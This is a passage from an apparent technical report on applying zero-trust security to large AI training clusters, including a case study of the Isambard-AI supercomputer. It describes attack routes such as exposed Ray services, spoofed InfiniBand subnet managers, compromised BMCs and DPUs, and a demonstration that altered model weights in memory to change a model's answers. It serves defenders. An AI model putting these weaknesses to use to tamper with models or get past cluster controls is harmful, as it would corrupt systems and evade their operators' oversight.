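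In March 2024 another security firm, Oligo, reported that attackers had been breaking into internet-exposed Ray clusters since September 2023, and called the campaign ShadowRay. The attackers stole credentials and used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo argued that the vulnerability's disputed status had made the problem easy to miss, since some security scanners don't report disputed vulnerabilities. Anyscale responded with a tool that lets operators check whether their cluster is reachable from outside.

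Anyscale's argument relies entirely on the network perimeter, which zero trust rejects as a basis for trust. An intruder on one compute node is already inside the controlled network and can use an open Ray service as easily as the ShadowRay attackers did. Anyscale was still right that a login would not have made Ray safe to share between people who distrust each other, because anyone who got past it could run any code, and the victims had ignored the documentation.

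In late 2025 Anyscale added token authentication to Ray 2.52 as an option that users had to turn on. When it is enabled, Ray rejects any request that doesn't include a secret token. The whole cluster shares one token, which every node has to hold, so it keeps strangers out but doesn't separate one user from another. This leaves Ray in much the same position as Slurm. A site that needs to separate teams has to give each one its own Ray cluster, with its own token and network.

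### The InfiniBand subnet manager

On an InfiniBand fabric, a program called the subnet manager assigns an address to every port and calculates traffic routes. It usually runs on a switch or a dedicated server, with another copy ready to take over. Central control makes the fabric fast and simple because the switches only have to follow the tables they receive, but they need a way to distinguish the real subnet manager from an impostor.

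Nolte and colleagues consider an attacker who uses hijacked nodes to imitate the subnet manager and send the switches malicious settings. This could disrupt or reroute traffic for the whole fabric, including jobs unrelated to the hijacked nodes. Nolte and colleagues also mention that a node could fake its source address to interfere with a job running elsewhere.

An InfiniBand port can require a management key, a 64-bit number, before it accepts new settings. A key of zero turns this check off, and zero is the default in OpenSM, the open-source subnet manager. An operator can set a nonzero key, and NVIDIA's management software can also restrict which machines may act as subnet manager. Both are settings on existing equipment and do not slow training traffic.

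The subnet manager can also divide the fabric into partitions, so that ports in one partition can't exchange traffic with ports in another. By default, every port belongs to one common partition. Within a partition, a port is either a full or a limited member, and two limited members can't communicate with each other. For storage, an operator can make the file servers full members and the compute nodes limited members. But the nodes in a training job all need to communicate with each other, so each job or tenant needs its own partition. If the switches as well as the network cards enforce the partitions, an intruder who controls a card still can't cross into another partition.

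InfiniBand sends these keys unencrypted, and no setting changes that, so anyone able to observe the traffic can read and use them. The keys are still well worth using, because an ordinary compromised node can observe only its own traffic, not the rest of the fabric's.

### Management controllers and firmware

Every server also contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard with its own processor and network connection. An administrator can use it to restart the server, install an operating system or update the firmware, even when the main processor is off. Clusters need these controllers because administrators can't manage thousands of servers in person. The controllers have to run below the operating system to do this, and an operating system can't reliably detect changes made from below.

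Eclypsium's *AI Infrastructure Assurance for Mission Critical Systems* (2026) warns that a compromised BMC can weaken or bypass the zero-trust controls above it. Eclypsium sells firmware-checking products and so has an interest in this warning, but the danger is real. In March 2025 the company disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's widely used BMC software that let remote attackers bypass the login. Three months later the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited, the first BMC flaw on that list according to Cyber Security News (2026).

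On 29 October 2026 Eclypsium published a demonstration, carried out with NVIDIA on NVIDIA hardware, of what such access could do to an AI model. The researchers changed a model's weights in memory while it was answering questions. 何 (2026) reports in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* that one altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The change took less than a minute, and users had no sign of it.

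According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), the attack required access to the BMC or to the data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, and worked only if certain protections were off. An NVIDIA spokesperson said that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them. Two outside hardware experts who reviewed the work for CNN found it credible. Eclypsium said the problem was not specific to NVIDIA's products.

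Both companies had a commercial interest in the demonstration. Eclypsium had joined NVIDIA's programme for startups the previous December (Eclypsium, 2025), and NVIDIA was promoting its own new security platform. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible on a badly configured system, but not how many real clusters have the protections turned off, which matters more to an operator.

Verifying a model's file and the server's software before the model starts is not enough for zero trust, because an attacker can change the copy in memory afterwards. Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), calls this "an integrity gap". The experiment used a finished model, but a training job also holds its weights in memory, for weeks at a time, and saves them at regular intervals. The job could save altered weights to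 a checkpoint, which would then pass every check for changes made after it was saved.

The DPU's role in the attack is awkward because a DPU is also one of the best places to enforce access policy separately from the server. Because a DPU has so much power over the server's traffic and memory, it needs at least as much protection as the server.

Several protections are already available. The server can reject firmware without a valid signature, and attestation can report which version started. The processor's input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) can restrict which areas of memory a device, such as a network card, can read or change. Operators can install updates promptly and keep the BMCs on a network that compute nodes can't reach. These protections mostly require configuration, but the operator of a large cluster has to configure every server correctly and check that it stays that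 way.

Confidential computing goes further by encrypting a job's memory so that the host's operating system and BMC cannot read the model. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes an arrangement in which the platform operator runs the physical servers and their firmware updates but is not allowed to see unencrypted weights, the keys to them or the contents of the job's memory. The host's operating system and BMC can still switch the server off, and the job still has to trust the processor, the GPU and the firmware inside both. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing also slows training.

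The table sets out each component's trust assumption and the fix available for it.

| Component | What it trusts | Kind of trust | Available fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slurm user authentication | Any machine that holds the shared key | Design | Slurm's own plugin makes keys easier to replace; signed job scripts for sensitive work |
| Slurm service traffic | The internal network | Option few sites enable | TLS with a certificate for each machine |
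| NFS | The user ID that a client reports | Default | Kerberos |
| Lustre | The user ID that a client reports | Default, with stronger options that many sites leave off | Nodemap with shared keys, or Kerberos |
| PyTorch distributed and NCCL | Every process that can connect | Design | A separate network for each job or tenant |
| PyTorch checkpoint loading | Formerly, any instructions in the file | Default, changed in version 2.6 | Keep the safe mode on |
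| Ray | Anyone who can connect | Default | Token authentication from version 2.52, and a separate cluster for each team |
| InfiniBand subnet manager | Any node that sends valid management messages | Default; the unencrypted keys are part of the design | Management keys, a list of permitted managers, partitions enforced by switches |
| BMC, DPU and other firmware | Whatever runs below the operating system | Design | Signed firmware, attestation, IOMMU, a separate management network, confidential computing |

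## Where access decisions can be made and enforced

An enforcement point can't apply policy beyond its own position, as Rose and colleagues point out. The operator therefore sets the size of the implicit trust zone by choosing where to place the last check.

The number of pairs of nodes that can contact each other is a rough measure of the zone's size. In a cluster of 4,000 nodes running four jobs of 1,000 nodes each, a gateway at the entrance with no checks further in leaves about 8 million pairs, because any node can reach any other. If the switches block traffic between the four jobs, about 2 million pairs remain. If each node can contact only ten peers, the number falls to 20,000. That last reduction gives less protection than the number suggests, because an intruder can move from peer to peer, and a false gradient still affects the whole job through averaging.

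Where a check runs also determines what information it can use. The scheduler records who owns a job, but the job's traffic bypasses the scheduler and passes through switches that have no record of the owner. Much of the work of bringing zero trust to a cluster is getting the scheduler's information to the equipment that can block access.

### Six positions compared

| Position | Information available | What it can block | How often it decides | Who could subvert it |
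|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login gateway | User, device, place and time | People and outside programs | Once per login | Identity administrators; anyone with a stolen session |
| Scheduler and job-start scripts | User, project, requested resources, assigned nodes | Jobs, and nodes that fail a check | Once per job, plus once per node at each start | Scheduler administrators; holders of the shared Slurm key; root on a node, for scripts that run there |
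| Node's kernel | Users, processes, files, new connections | A process's access to files, GPUs and the network | Up to thousands of times a second, locally | Root on the node |
| DPU | Traffic through the card; some host memory | Destinations and storage requests | When a connection opens or the policy changes | DPU administrators; attackers who alter its firmware |
| Fabric switch or subnet manager | Ports, addresses, partitions | Traffic between jobs or tenants | When a job starts or ends | Fabric administrators |
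| Storage gateway | User or job, file, type of request, amount of data | Reading, writing or deleting particular files | Each time a program opens a file | Storage administrators; anyone who can mount the files another way |

Of the six positions, the login gateway is closest to the enterprise model, and the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Britain already runs one. It is the only position where a person is normally present to supply a second login factor. But it can't control what an engineer's job does after submission.

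Slurm gives the operator two places to add checks. The central controller can run a plugin that checks every new job and can reject the job, for example because the project has no right to the dataset it requests. Each assigned node can also run a script called a prolog, with root privileges, before the user's program starts. If the prolog fails, Slurm takes the node out of service and puts the job back in the queue. By default, the prolog runs only when the first part of the job reaches the node, but the operator can set it to run as soon as Slurm assigns the nodes. Because the prolog runs on the machine it is checking, an intruder who already has root there can make it report success.

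The kernel has the most detailed information, because programs must go through it to open a file or start a connection. Linux control groups (cgroups) limit which GPUs and how much memory a set of processes can use. An administrator can also use eBPF to load small programs that run in the kernel at chosen events and can refuse a request. An eBPF program could stop a training process from contacting an unfamiliar address over an ordinary connection. It could also act when a process sets up RDMA, but not on the transfers that follow.

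These checks are fast because the node makes them itself, using rules it already holds. But anyone with root access to the node can remove them, and a flaw in shared software can weaken them at many sites at once. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, cites a critical flaw in NVIDIA's container toolkit, which a large share of the world's AI jobs use. The flaw, which Wiz Research disclosed in 2025, let a program escape from its container.

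A switch is much harder for a compromised node to tamper with, provided the operator has set the management keys. Its rules are coarse, though, and someone has to keep them in sync with the scheduler. The network-software company Netris argues in a press release carried by Pipeline that server-assignment software typically doesn't extend tenant separation to physical switches. Netris has an interest in making this claim because its own product fills that gap. It says the product manages Ethernet switches and DPUs as one fabric and can give a tenant anything from a group of servers to a single GPU.

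A storage gateway is a server that receives file requests, checks them and passes them to the file system. It can apply different rules to reading, writing and deleting, which no switch can do. If the data also passes through the gateway, it needs enough capacity to carry checkpoints. A common way of training stores about 14 bytes per parameter in a checkpoint, so a model with 102 billion parameters produces about 1.4 terabytes, and saving that within a minute takes 24 gigabytes a second. An operator can spread the load over several gateways, or have the gateway approve each file and let the data travel directly to the storage servers. In the second design, the storage servers must verify the approval themselves, because otherwise a node can bypass the gateway.

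### What a DPU can enforce after its host is compromised

A DPU runs its own operating system, and traffic on the networks it serves must pass through it. An intruder with root on the host can stop every security program running there. However, because the host uses the DPU as a network card, the intruder can send it packets but cannot change its rules.

This protection depends on closing the host's other routes into the DPU. On NVIDIA's BlueField cards, the host's administrator can normally reach the DPU's operating system over the server's internal connections. Zero-trust mode closes that route, and Netris uses it when configuring the cards. The DPU must also boot genuine software. NVIDIA's datasheet for its current model, BlueField-4, lists secure boot, secure firmware updates and attestation, which lets a policy engine check the DPU as well as the host.

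If an intruder gains root on one node of a training job, that node's DPU can still block connections to other tenants' nodes, the management network and the internet. It can't stop the node from sending a false gradient to a peer, because the policy allows that traffic.

The same separation could help with storage, where the main weakness is that file servers accept whatever user ID a node reports. In *Zero trust ingredients for a modern data center*, Newburn (2023) proposed giving the storage credentials to the DPU instead of the node. The DPU would connect to the file server, translate the requests and encrypt them. The scheduler would supply a list of which users have jobs on which nodes. If only users A and B have jobs on node 1, its DPU could open their files but not user C's, even if an intruder with root on node 1 requested C's files under C's ID. Newburn, an engineer at NVIDIA, presented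 this design in conference slides, without test results.

A DPU has little access to GPU memory, which holds the weights during training. NVIDIA's Argus software runs on the DPU and inspects parts of the host's memory for signs of attack. According to NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features*, Argus can now also collect key GPU metrics without a program on the host. These metrics can show that a GPU is behaving oddly, but probably not that somebody has altered a few weights. Confidential computing, which encrypts a job's memory, may further limit what a DPU can inspect. Newburn's slides include a possible future design in which one protected environment covers the CPU, GPU and DPU together.

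More GPUs can now exchange data over NVLink, where network rules don't apply. On Lablup's servers, NVLink connected eight GPUs inside one machine. In NVIDIA's new Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, it connects 72 GPUs across 18 compute trays, each of which is a server. Two servers in the same rack can therefore exchange data without using a network card, so network rules alone can't separate their GPUs. The operator also has to partition NVLink, using other software.

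### BlueField-4 and Scale-In

In many GPU servers, gradients don't pass through the DPU. In these servers, the DPU protects the front-end network, which leads to users and storage, while separate network cards connect the GPUs to the fabric. Software on the host typically configures those cards. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that NVIDIA criticised this arrangement at the conference, arguing that it leaves fabric traffic without isolation.

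NVIDIA announced its alternative, Astra, at the CES trade show in January 2026. NVIDIA says the BlueField-4 DPU connects directly to each ConnectX-9 fabric card inside the server. The DPU sets the rules, the cards apply them in hardware, and the host's operating system cannot access the settings.

The work is divided this way because the DPU has much less bandwidth than the fabric. According to NVIDIA, the DPU's link carries 800 gigabits a second, while the four fabric paths in each tray carry 1.6 terabits a second each, or 6.4 in total. Sending all the gradients through the DPU would cut the fabric to an eighth of its speed. Astra makes each card a policy enforcement point, so the gradients keep their direct route.

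In August 2026 NVIDIA introduced Scale-In, its name for the network that connects a cluster's servers to users, data and services. It combines the BlueField-4 DPU with Ethernet switches and a software collection called DOCA. One DOCA component filters network traffic, another enforces rules on file access, and a third, Argus, looks for attacks. The DPU also starts the server and loads its operating system over the network, so the rules can be in place before a tenant's software runs. *AI networking adds security* (Albertson, 2026) notes that NVIDIA added a product called Sentry in September. Sentry uses the same DPU to check requests made by AI agents, according to NVIDIA (2026), and isn't meant for traffic between training nodes.

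Vera Rubin hardware is now on sale in large quantities. In May, NVIDIA (2026) scheduled the first production shipments for the autumn, and the platform brought in $20 billion in one quarter (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

It is less clear how much of the security software buyers can use, or have turned on. The datasheet, dated June 2026, limits Astra to "select" Rubin platforms and refers readers to the DOCA release notes for available features. In its May announcement, NVIDIA also warns that many of the products and features described there "remain in various stages".

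Judging by the previous generation, software can lag well behind hardware. BlueField-3 went on general sale in 2023, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia reveals BlueField-4 DPU, packed with 64-Core Grace CPU*, but the notes for DOCA 3.1 in NVIDIA's *Networking DOCA SDK Documentation* still list zero-trust deployment on whole rented servers as a beta feature. The notes also give a maximum of about 1,000 BlueField cards per cluster, which would be enough for a 1,000-node job with almost no spares. Later versions may have raised that limit.

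NVIDIA claims that tenants cannot disable or bypass the controls and that enforcement runs at full network speed. It also says that giving each network card its own processor and memory would use four times as much power. At Hot Chips it demonstrated Astra live and showed bandwidth rising in step with the number of cards. ServeTheHome reported on the talk but didn't test the product, and there seem to be no independent tests so far. The most useful test for an operator would be to give a skilled team root on one host and see whether they could reach another tenant's node.

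### One job on 1,000 nodes

Suppose a laboratory has checks at all six positions, and an engineer wants to train a model on 1,000 nodes.

When an engineer logs in, the laboratory's identity service is the policy decision point (PDP) and the login gateway is the policy enforcement point (PEP). The engineer then submits a job script that names the dataset and an output directory. At this stage, the rules in Slurm's submission plugin are the PDP, and the Slurm controller is the PEP because it refuses to queue a job that breaks them. A job that passes receives its own workload identity, so nobody needs to be present for the later checks.

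**Allocation.** Slurm picks 1,000 free nodes. A verification service, acting as the PDP, compares each node's attestation report with the approved firmware and system software. The Slurm controller is again the PEP and starts the program only on nodes that pass. Enforcing this in the controller is safer than in a prolog on the node, for the reason given earlier.

At this scale, even a very accurate check can delay most job starts. If it wrongly rejects one healthy node in 1,000, 63% of job starts will have at least one rejection and, with no spare nodes, will have to wait. Five spare nodes would reduce the share of delayed starts to less than one in 1,000.

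**Connection set-up.** A fabric policy service is the PDP. It takes the list of nodes from Slurm and makes a single decision that these nodes may communicate with each other but with no other compute nodes. It sends this rule to 1,000 DPUs, which load it into the fabric cards that serve as PEPs. On InfiniBand, the subnet manager can put the nodes into one partition, with the switches as PEPs.

The access rule has to be in place before the training job starts, because NCCL accepts any process that manages to join. The hardware then checks each packet against the stored rule, so the job can exchange gradients for weeks without another request to the policy decision point (PDP).

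**Data reading.** The storage policy service, as PDP, decides whether the job's identity may read the dataset. The PEP is the storage gateway, or each node's DPU if the laboratory uses Newburn's design. The service should decide once for the whole job, and the gateway can then check each file request against the permission it holds. If the dataset has 100,000 files and every node opens all of them, deciding file by file would mean 100 million requests to the service.

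**Checkpoint writing.** The storage policy service and the gateway keep the same roles, and least privilege is easier to apply here than on the fabric. The job needs to create new files in its own directory and read the latest checkpoint after a failure. It doesn't need to overwrite or delete old checkpoints. If it lacks those permissions, an intruder inside the job could save a corrupted checkpoint but couldn't destroy the good ones.

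One small job can delete old checkpoints and another can copy finished ones elsewhere, each under its own identity. Only the copying job needs a route out of the cluster, so the DPUs can block connections from all 1,000 training nodes to outside addresses. The training job can then read the weights but can't send them directly out of the cluster. A key service can add another enforcement point by decrypting checkpoints only for authorized jobs.

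Starting this job takes about 1,000 decisions, nearly all of them attestation checks, because the fabric service approves the group as a whole. Approving each node's ten connections separately would take about ten times as many.

### When the decision service fails

Under zero trust, machines can't connect without the PDP's permission, so its failure can stop the whole organisation. Rose and colleagues list possible causes, including a flood of hostile traffic, a hosting provider's mistake and a network fault that cuts the PDP off from the machines it controls. They recommend running copies in several locations, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Even a service available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year.

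An enforcement point that gets no answer from the policy decision point (PDP) can fail open and allow the request, or fail closed and refuse it. Failing open keeps the cluster working, but it lets an attacker gain access by disabling the PDP. Failing closed prevents this but may stop the training job.

How much damage failing closed does depends on how often the job needs an answer. Suppose the fabric cards need a new permission every five minutes and close their connections without one. A one-hour outage then certainly stops the job. If the job needs the PDP only when it starts, the outage matters only if the job happens to fail and restart within that hour. For a job interrupted every 3.1 hours on average, as Meta's was, and at random times, the chance is

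$$1 - e^{-1/3.1} \approx 0.28$$

Cached decisions reduce this risk. The PDP gives the enforcement point a signed permission that it can use until a set expiry time. NIST's third tenet allows this because it permits access based on a recent evaluation. If a permission lasts four hours and the enforcement point renews it every hour, the job can keep running for at least three hours after the PDP goes down.

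Caching access decisions slows revocation. While the PDP is working, it can make the enforcement point cancel a permission immediately. During an outage, a node that should have lost access may keep it for up to four hours. A longer cache protects the job better but leaves the weights less protected, so operators should set the expiry time according to the risk they accept rather than rely on a product's default.

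Cached access decisions need to be stored on the DPU, the switch or the storage gateway, where root on the host can't edit them. Each decision should also specify the job and its nodes, so that nobody can reuse it elsewhere.

If a node fails during an outage, the job can't restart because the replacement node isn't on the cached list. To avoid this, the PDP can approve a few spare nodes in advance and let the DPUs activate one when Slurm reports a failure. The DPUs would have to trust Slurm's report, but only for those few nodes.

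An operator can choose different failure behaviour for different actions. Logins, new jobs and copies leaving the cluster can fail closed, since an hour's delay is minor compared with a stolen model. Connections within a running job can continue under their last approved rules until the permission expires. This seems better than applying either behaviour everywhere, but the operator has to test each kind of failure before a real one occurs.

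### The power of the scheduler and the PDP

Moving enforcement off the nodes reduces what an intruder gains by compromising any one of them, but makes the systems that issue the rules more valuable targets. In Newburn's storage design, the DPU relies on the scheduler's list of users and nodes. Anyone who can change that list can make a DPU open another user's files.

An intruder may not need to change it. With a stolen copy of Slurm's shared key, the intruder can submit a job under user A's ID. Slurm then correctly reports that A has a job on that node, and the DPU connects to A's files. Having users sign their job scripts, as in Nolte and colleagues' method, would close this gap if the DPU or the storage service checked the signature independently.

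Administrators can do as much damage by changing the access rules as by stealing. Rose and colleagues warn that anyone who can edit the policy engine's rules may make unapproved changes or mistakes that disrupt the organisation, and that a compromised policy administrator could approve access that the rules forbid. They call for logging and auditing every change. On a cluster, it would also make sense to require a second person's approval and to try a new rule on a few idle nodes first, since a typo in a fabric rule could disconnect 1,000 nodes at once. Read access to the rules needs limits too, because an attacker could use them to learn which accounts can reach the weights.

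Programs that do administrative work carry a similar risk. The restart program on a training cluster can add a node to a running job without human involvement. Rose and colleagues point out that such programs may log in with only a simple key where a person would need several authentication factors, and that an attacker might trick one into acting for them. The restart program therefore needs narrow rights, such as permission to choose from the approved spares but not to approve new ones.

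Relying on one supplier also concentrates risk. On a Vera Rubin system, NVIDIA makes the GPUs, the network cards, the DPUs and much of the software that sets their rules. Vellante (2026), in *Nvidia's scale-in play*, expects the DPU's wider security role to build trust in AI systems and strengthen NVIDIA's hold on the market. Buying matched parts makes it easier to apply one policy across the machine, but a single flaw could then affect several layers of protection. Rose and colleagues add that an organisation tied to one provider's formats may be unable to switch providers after a security failure without great expense.

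An operator can limit this dependence by having the storage service check identities itself and keeping the policy rules in a format that other products can read. Having separate administrators for the DPUs and the switches would also help, as long as the switches enforce their own partitions.

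## Zero trust on the Isambard-AI supercomputer

The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) runs Isambard-AI, a national AI supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 NVIDIA Grace-Hopper superchips, each combining a CPU and a GPU. BriCS has published how it controls access to the machine, which allows a real system to be compared with the zero-trust model. The supercomputer's users come from universities, start-ups and government bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute, so BriCS can't manage their laptops the way a company manages its employees' machines.

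*Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design* is the main account of the access design. Alam and colleagues wrote it in 2024, when only the first 168 superchips were in place.

### Four domains and an identity broker

The design follows NIST's zones for supercomputers and divides its components among four operating domains. The first, in Amazon's public cloud, holds identity services such as the administrators' accounts. The second contains shared entry services, including the jump host, a small hardened server that relays users' connections. The third contains the supercomputers, and the fourth is an off-site security centre that collects logs from all the systems. An intruder who takes over a compute node therefore doesn't automatically control the accounts or the logs.

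An identity broker accepts logins from many institutions and translates each one into a local account with known permissions. On Isambard-AI, two services do this together. MyAccessID, a login service for European research, sends researchers to their own university's login page. It then passes their name, institution and email address to Waldur, the portal software (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, *Isambard-AI*, 2024). Waldur finds the matching account and keeps the list of projects and roles.

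Under this arrangement, researchers lose access to Isambard-AI when they leave a university and it closes their account. But BriCS depends on how carefully each university checks identities, so an impostor who fools one university's help desk could get in. A few universities don't support MyAccessID properly, and BriCS can issue their staff an account from its own "IDP of last resort" (identity provider).

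### A researcher's login, step by step

1. The leader of an approved project invites the researcher, who registers with a university identity. The leader confirms that the right person has joined. This happens once per project.
2. On each working day, the researcher runs a small program called Clifton on their laptop. It opens a browser, where the researcher logs in through their university with a second factor.
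3. The portal checks which projects the researcher belongs to and issues a token. Clifton passes the token to a certificate authority called Conch. According to the *Conch* documentation, this service validates the token with its issuer and works out which accounts the researcher may use. It then issues a signed SSH certificate listing them.
4. The researcher connects with SSH, the standard program for remote command lines. The connection goes through the jump host to a login node, which the system picks at random.
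5. The researcher arrives in a Unix account that belongs to one project. Someone with two projects has two accounts and chooses between them when connecting.

The certificate expires after 12 hours, according to BriCS's *Log in (SSH and Clifton)*. In NIST's terms, the portal and Conch act as the PDP, and the jump host and login node act as the PEP.

The certificate works like a cached decision because an SSH server can verify its signature without contacting the portal. Researchers who already have a certificate should therefore still be able to log in during a portal outage. But if a project leader removes someone at noon, a certificate issued to them that morning may still work until the evening, unless BriCS blocks the account another way.

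Giving researchers a separate account for each project limits what an intruder can reach. A malicious program running in one project's account can't simply open the files of the researcher's other projects. The separation protects less against theft from the researcher's laptop, because one certificate covers all their projects. A thief who copies the certificate and its private key can use every one of those accounts until the certificate expires.

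The 12-hour limit also applies more strictly to new connections than to existing ones. An SSH server normally checks a certificate only when the connection opens, and the login node closes a session only after 24 hours without input, so an active session can outlast its certificate. BriCS addresses this with a rule against sessions that continue after the user disconnects, because they would bypass the limit. Staff may end such sessions without warning, and the access terms also forbid AI agents from getting around the limit. Slurm jobs, however, are meant to keep running after the researcher's login expires.

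### Administrators and the management API

Administrators use separate identities and a separate access route. Their accounts are in Amazon's cloud, and they log in with a hardware key, a physical device that supplies the second factor. According to *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity* (Williams and Alam, 2024), they then open a VPN connection, use SSH over it to reach an access node, and continue to an administration node. Each administrator receives only the roles their work requires, and only for a short time.

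A stolen university password therefore can't be used to reach the administration nodes. Williams and Alam list overload of the shared SSH gateway among the system's vulnerabilities, and the separate route also lets administrators get in to fix the gateway if that happens.

Many administrative tasks go through a management API, which people and programs use to send commands to the machine's control software. Every request needs a valid token. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues explain that a rule can allow only one type of action on one part of the API, with specified parameters. Open Policy Agent checks requests against the rules, and a gateway in front of the services enforces them. The services also have workload identities, encrypt their connections, and check each other's certificates.

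This design is very close to the HR database example, with a policy engine and a gateway directly in front of the resource. In the conference talk *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC*, Williams (2024) summed it up as "Service→service is zero-trust". That fairly describes the management services, but it doesn't cover the traffic between compute nodes in a training job.

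### Kill switches outside the cluster

The design also includes kill switches controlled by people outside the cluster. The off-site security centre sends its logs to the University of Bristol's security monitoring system, which is tied to a switch that can cut the network connection. An intruder with root access to every Isambard node can't disable that switch from inside the cluster.

Speed limits how much a kill switch can save. In April 2024, Isambard's outside connection ran through the university's network at two times 10 gigabits per second. At full speed, the 204 gigabytes of weights in a 102-billion-parameter model could leave in 82 seconds. Williams and Alam's slides also show a planned direct connection ten times as fast, which would cut this to about eight seconds. A switch that waits for somebody to read an alert would probably be too late to stop such a theft. (A direct connection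 would also bypass the university's network, so the kill switch would have to cover it separately.)

The switch is more useful against an intruder who needs days to explore the system. Williams and Alam said their main aims were to limit the damage from an incident and keep a reliable audit trail. However, the network switch also disconnects legitimate users and does not stop traffic between the nodes.

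### Comparison with the seven tenets

| Tenet | On Isambard-AI | How far met |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Everything is a resource | Projects, login nodes and management functions have separate permissions; nodes within a job don't | Mostly |
| 2. All communication protected | Encrypted logins and management traffic; fabric and shared storage are the weak points | Partly |
| 3. Access per session, least privilege | One account per project, but one certificate for all of a user's projects | Mostly |
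| 4. Decisions use current conditions | Identity and project membership, but not the state of the laptop | Partly |
| 5. Own equipment monitored | Central logs; compute nodes start from a read-only system image | Partly |
| 6. Checks continue during access | New certificate every 12 hours, but sessions can outlast it | Partly |
| 7. Information collected and used | Off-site security centre receives logs from all systems | Met by design |

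Isambard-AI differs most clearly from Google's system on the fourth tenet. At Google, a laptop without a critical patch could lose access. Clifton runs on ordinary Mac, Linux and Windows computers, and BriCS's login guide sets no security requirements for them. A university might check the device on its own login page, but McIntosh-Smith and colleagues don't list the laptop's condition among the details that reach Waldur, so BriCS can't base a rule on it. This would be hard for a national facility to fix, because thousands of people would have to let it inspect computers that belong to other organisations.

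### Where the implicit trust zone begins

The 2024 design paper states that all data flowing through the design is encrypted, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that encryption is not widely adopted in high-performance networks and parallel file systems. It lists system-level encryption and multi-tenancy (keeping several groups of users apart on one machine) as work in progress.

The statements are consistent if "all data" means data on the access path. Browser logins, SSH sessions, the administrators' VPN and calls to the management API are encrypted. Training traffic mostly stays on the fabric and is far larger in volume. Each superchip has a 200-gigabit network card, so one superchip can send data as fast as the entire planned outside connection can carry it.

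The fabric, HPE's Slingshot, separates jobs from each other by grouping network endpoints into virtual networks, each with an identification number called a VNI. The hardware puts the VNI on every RDMA packet and keeps packets inside their own virtual network. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues note that users can't see or change the VNI. The virtual networks limit who can receive the traffic but don't encrypt it.

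*Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a job starts, a privileged service on each node, such as Slurm's plugin, sets which users may open RDMA connections and which VNIs they may use. The switches keep the virtual networks apart if the operator has turned on enforcement. An intruder with root access to a node could probably change that node's settings, so the separation depends on what the switches will accept from it.

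The implicit trust zone on the fabric therefore begins at the edge of a job's virtual network. If a training job takes all 1,320 nodes of the main system, the zone contains 5,280 superchips with no checks between them.

For shared files, the zone may begin as early as the login node. The main storage system uses Lustre, and McIntosh-Smith and colleagues point out that users can't run code on its servers, which removes one way of attacking them. But by default, Lustre trusts the user ID that a node reports. Unless BriCS has changed this, the separate Unix accounts don't protect a project's files from an intruder with root on a node.

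BriCS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes the centre responsible for securing the infrastructure and users responsible for their data and applications. A team with a valuable model may therefore need to add its own protection. If it wants encrypted checkpoints on shared storage, it should plan to encrypt them itself.

### Changes since 2024

Phase 2, with the other 5,280 superchips, arrived in March 2025, and the full machine officially opened that July, according to insideHPC's *£225M HPE-NVIDIA ‘Isambard-AI’ Supercomputer Launched in UK* (2025). Its data centre stands in a car park and has biometric locks and cameras. In *Co-design, deployment and operation of a Modular Data Centre*, Alam, Barnes and colleagues (2025) list the need for detailed physical security plans at such a site among the lessons they learned late.

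The login system now serves thousands of people. A newer portal, AIRRPortal, creates accounts, storage and permissions within seconds of a project's approval, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*. This spares researchers a long wait, but a mistake or break-in at the portal could grant improper access just as quickly. BriCS has open-sourced Clifton and Conch, so outsiders can inspect the code that handles certificates, though not how BriCS has configured it.

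The team has made the most progress on multi-tenancy. In 2024 the management software offered only what McIntosh-Smith and colleagues call "soft" multi-tenancy, in which a tenant receives whole nodes and their software settings. Watson and colleagues have since used Kubernetes to test a finer separation, in which containers from different tenants share a node. Ordinary Kubernetes network rules don't apply to RDMA, so the team gave each tenant's containers their own VNI and tied it to an identifier that a container can't change.

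In tests, two containers with the same VNI could communicate, but the connection failed when one side's VNI was changed. A third container was given the victim's VNI and service number to try to listen in, but it couldn't open a connection. The separation added no meaningful delay, although Kubernetes itself raised the latency of small messages from about 2.22 to 3.11 microseconds.

These early tests didn't include an attacker with root on the host, which controls the identifier. Watson and colleagues also point out that containers using the fabric currently run with a "privileged" setting, which gives an attacker many more options. The system isn't yet a production service, and Slurm still handles the largest jobs.

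One use of this work is FRIDGE, a project for analysing medical records and other sensitive data on national supercomputers. The supercomputer's operator isolates a group of nodes from the internet and the rest of the machine, then hands control of them to the organisation responsible for the data. That organisation connects the nodes to its own secure system through an encrypted tunnel. Watson and colleagues also encrypted the data on the nodes' local disks, but not on the large shared file system, so the encryption missing in 2024 is only partly in place.

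FRIDGE still requires the data owner to trust the host. O'Reilly (2026) says in *FRIDGE* that the operator has no legal right to look inside the isolated group but could technically do so by breaking the hosting agreement. A follow-on project called TRUSTEE is evaluating confidential computing as a way to prevent this.

Independent evidence of Isambard-AI's security is harder to find. TechInformed mentions penetration testing and "a full cyber assessment" but doesn't name the standard used. Two likely standards are the Cyber Assessment Framework, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre publishes for essential services, and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. There seems to be no public result for Isambard-AI under either. Jisc, which operates the UK Access Management Federation that connects British universities to the login system, has an ISO 27001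 certificate that covers the federation but not the supercomputer.

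## Continuous verification and revocation for jobs that run for weeks

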